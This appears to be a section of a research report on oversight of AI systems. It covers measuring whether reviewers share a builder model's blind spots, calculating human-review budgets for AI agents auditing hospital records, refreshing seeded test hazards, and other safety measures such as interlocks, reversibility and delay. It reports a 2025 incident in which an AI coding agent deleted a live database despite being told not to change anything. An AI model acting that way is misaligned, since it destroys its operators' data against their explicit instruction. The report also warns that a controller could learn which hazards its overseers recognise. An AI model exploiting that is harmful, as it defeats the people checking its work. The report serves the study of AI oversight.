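Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure whether a reviewer tends to miss the particular flaws that a system produces. The proposal concerns software that AI models write, defend and test, but the reviewer can also be a person. Ghanem calls the system that produces the work the builder, and defines:

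coincident-failure ratio = escape rate ÷ (flaw rate × seeded miss rate)

The flaw rate is the share of the builder's outputs that contain a flaw, and the escape rate is the share that contain a flaw and get past the reviewer. The seeded miss rate is the share of flaws from an independent source that the reviewer misses. Testers estimate all three on a probe set, which contains cases with known flaws and matching cases without any. They then divide the escape rate by the product of the flaw rate and the seeded miss rate. A ratio of 1 indicates that the builder and the reviewer fail independently, and a higher ratio means that they tend to fail together.

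Suppose an AI model writes 1,000 code changes, and a thorough investigation finds flaws in 50. The reviewer approved 15 of those 50. The same reviewer missed 10 of 100 flaws that an outside team had planted. The ratio is:

0.015 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1) = 3

The reviewer misses 30% of the model's own flaws but 10% of the planted ones. Using the 10% figure in a fault tree would therefore underestimate the number of escaped flaws by a factor of three. Because there are so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 1.5 to 6.

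A ratio can be high because the reviewer shares the model's blind spots or because the outside team planted flaws that were too easy to find. Both affect the budget in the same way, but the first problem calls for a different reviewer and the second for better tests.

The ratio can also be too low, because it leaves out any flaw that fools both the investigators and the reviewer. A ratio near 1 doesn't mean that the reviewer is good, either. A similar ratio for Anthropic's testers and its classifier is only 1.1, although the testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

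Ghanem has not yet measured the ratio and presents a protocol for others to try. Testers would measure a separate ratio for each class of flaw, since a reviewer may be independent of the builder on memory errors but not on access rules. They would repeat the measurements whenever either model changed. For human reviewers, Ghanem predicts a higher ratio if they see the machine's verdict before recording their own. An experiment could test this by varying whether reviewers see that verdict before or after recording theirs.

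### How much human review does a target need?

Chatrath and colleagues start from a reliability target and calculate how much work people must review to meet it. In their main example, AI agents audit hospital records and state how confident they are in each answer. The hospital accepts confident answers and sends the rest to a clinician, so:

reliability = share accepted × agent's accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewer's success rate

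Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to check it. A system qualified only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability reached the 76% target.

| AI system | Accuracy alone | Cases reviewed | Lowest reviewer success rate that still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
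| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 89.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human review, and its stated confidence is less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2% with 10.9% of cases reviewed, but it did not qualify because the lower bound of that estimate was 72.5%.

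Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would succeed 90% of the time, but no clinician reviewed any of these cases. Because no agent did better than 90% on the cases it kept, the assumption also capped the reliability of every combination at 90%.

The last column of the table is more useful to a hospital than the assumption. Subtracting each success rate from 1 gives the reviewer's failure budget, which is about 0.32 with Sonnet 5, 0.20 with GPT-5.4 and 0.11 with GPT-5.6-Luna. The hospital could test its clinicians against that budget, but it would have to use cases like those the agent refers, which are probably harder than average. If clinicians succeeded on only 70% of the referred cases, their failure rate of 0.30 would be within the budget for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4.

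### When the hazards change

A seeded test can only cover hazards that somebody thought to include. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes this point about errors planted in AI-assisted research, such as a wrong sign or an unsuitable statistical test. Complete coverage may be impossible for AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers cannot list every failure in advance because they build agents to work flexibly across many uses.

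The gap between an overseer's measured and real miss probability can widen as a system adapts to its overseers. When the plant's engineers corrected the conspicuous hazards, the overseer's real miss probability rose from 0.10 to 0.51. A test library with the old mix of hazards would still have given 0.10. If the plant retrains its controller on approvals, it should keep the seeded tests out of the training data, because the controller could otherwise learn which hazards its overseers recognise.

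The plant can reduce the problem by using fresh test hazards. It could take them from commands that experts later found hazardous, or ask a red team to devise commands that overseers are likely to approve. AI developers already have a similar source in control evaluations, where researchers generate attacks to test their safeguards. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* suggests scoring human auditors on the attacks a monitor flags, and repeating the test to estimate how long their ability lasts.

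Real defects can also reveal hazards that the library lacks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track defects in samples of AI-generated work, including each defect's severity, how long it went unnoticed and what kind of human review the work had received. But this record leaves out defects that nobody finds.

Changing a test makes its scores harder to compare over time. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, but a lower score afterwards could be due to either harder images or worse screeners. A plant could keep a small, secret set of test hazards unchanged to tell the difference. Ghanem recommends treating probe sets as sensitive and rotating them, since an adversary who learned their contents could prepare for them.

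Under the rules of Chatrath and colleagues, a material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases also requires new test runs, but a new reliability target requires only a new calculation. If the plant updated its controller every month and ran 30 tests each time, the overseer would spend about 120 hours a year on testing.

Reporting results by hazard type can save some of this work. If the plant knows that its overseer misses 5% of conspicuous hazards and 55% of inconspicuous ones, it can recalculate the average miss rate when the mix of hazards changes. It would need to retest the overseer only if the display, the hazards within each type or the overseer's performance changed. However, each type needs its own sample, so establishing an upper bound of 0.1 on the miss rate for each of ten types takes about 300 tests in total, all without a miss.

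The safety case should also list in advance the events that would end the overseer's credit, such as a new version of the controller, a real hazard of a type missing from the library, or too many missed tests. Suppose the plant runs 30 tests every quarter and withdraws credit after four or more misses. An overseer with a true miss probability of 0.05 would wrongly lose credit in about 6% of quarters, and one whose miss probability had risen to 0.3 would lose it in 99%. But one at 0.15, already over the budget, would keep it in about a third of quarters. After a withdrawal, the fault tree should use a miss probability of 1 until the overseer passes a new series of tests, so the plant must have extra protection ready or be willing to stop.

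### Revising the safety case

In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) propose revising the safety case throughout a system's life. They expect some of the designers' assumptions about people to become false in operation, so they want engineers to document each assumption, the conditions under which it holds and the evidence for it. Engineers use two diagrams, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to examine whether the design helps people anticipate and control what the system does in different scenarios. They repeat the process on a schedule and whenever a signal from operation suggests that an assumption has failed.

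One assumption about the controller might be that the overseer has 21 minutes to stop a hazardous command. If an update made the controller faster and cut this to 15 minutes, the old test results would no longer apply, even if the overseer had not yet missed a hazardous command. Engineers can use the diagrams to look for such assumptions, but they still need tests to estimate the miss probability.

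Overseers cannot do all of this monitoring themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look for changes across many outputs and redesign or retrain the system. A report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, concludes that oversight is effective only if organisations repeatedly evaluate and revise it. At the plant, someone other than the overseer should own the test library and have the authority to withdraw credit. This takes staff time even in years when nothing goes wrong.

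### When the overseer cannot meet the budget

If the plant cannot show that its overseer meets the budget, it should claim less risk reduction from the overseer and lower the risk in other ways. In the controller example, giving the overseer no credit leaves 0.01 harmful events a year, ten times the target. Each change in the table would be enough on its own to meet the target.

| Change | What it must achieve | Main costs |
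|---|---|---|
| Better interlock | PFD of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | Stricter engineering, testing and maintenance |
| Second interlock | Independent, with a PFD of 0.1 | More equipment and false shutdowns |
| Reversibility | Undo 90% of the hazardous commands that get through, before they do harm | Backups, and fast detection of errors |
| Delay | Give the overseer enough time to show a miss probability of 0.1 | Slower production and new tests |
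| Smaller consequences | Limit the harm so that one event in 100 years is tolerable | Lower output or more equipment |

Partial credit makes these changes easier. If the tests support a miss probability of 0.3, the second interlock needs a PFD of only about 0.33. In either case, the second interlock should have its own sensor, because a stuck shared transmitter could defeat both interlocks.

Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding how much a system may do without approval, because an error that can be undone causes only a limited loss. In one example, security software blocks a suspicious internet address, and the block expires automatically. Ghanem also describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction not to change anything. The company recovered the data from a snapshot.

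Undoing an action is often harder than this. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. Restoring the agents' state to a point before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Restoring an agent also does not undo its effects on other systems, and the restored agent may repeat an action such as a payment. An AI model classified the runs, so the exact counts are uncertain.

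Someone also has to notice the error while there is still time to undo it. In 72% of the failed runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

Delay holds up safe commands as well as hazardous ones, and some actions, such as isolating a computer that is leaking data, lose their value if delayed. For such cases, Ghanem suggests that an accountable person authorise a limited class of reversible actions in advance and audit them afterwards. The person then makes fewer decisions, but a mistake in setting the limits affects every action within them.

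Making the consequences smaller can also create more opportunities for failure. If the plant replaced one large vessel with ten small ones, each burst would do less harm, but the controller might issue ten times as many hazardous commands. With the same interlock and no credit for the overseer, the plant would have one burst every ten years. Even if it could tolerate one small burst every 100 years, that would be ten times its target rate.
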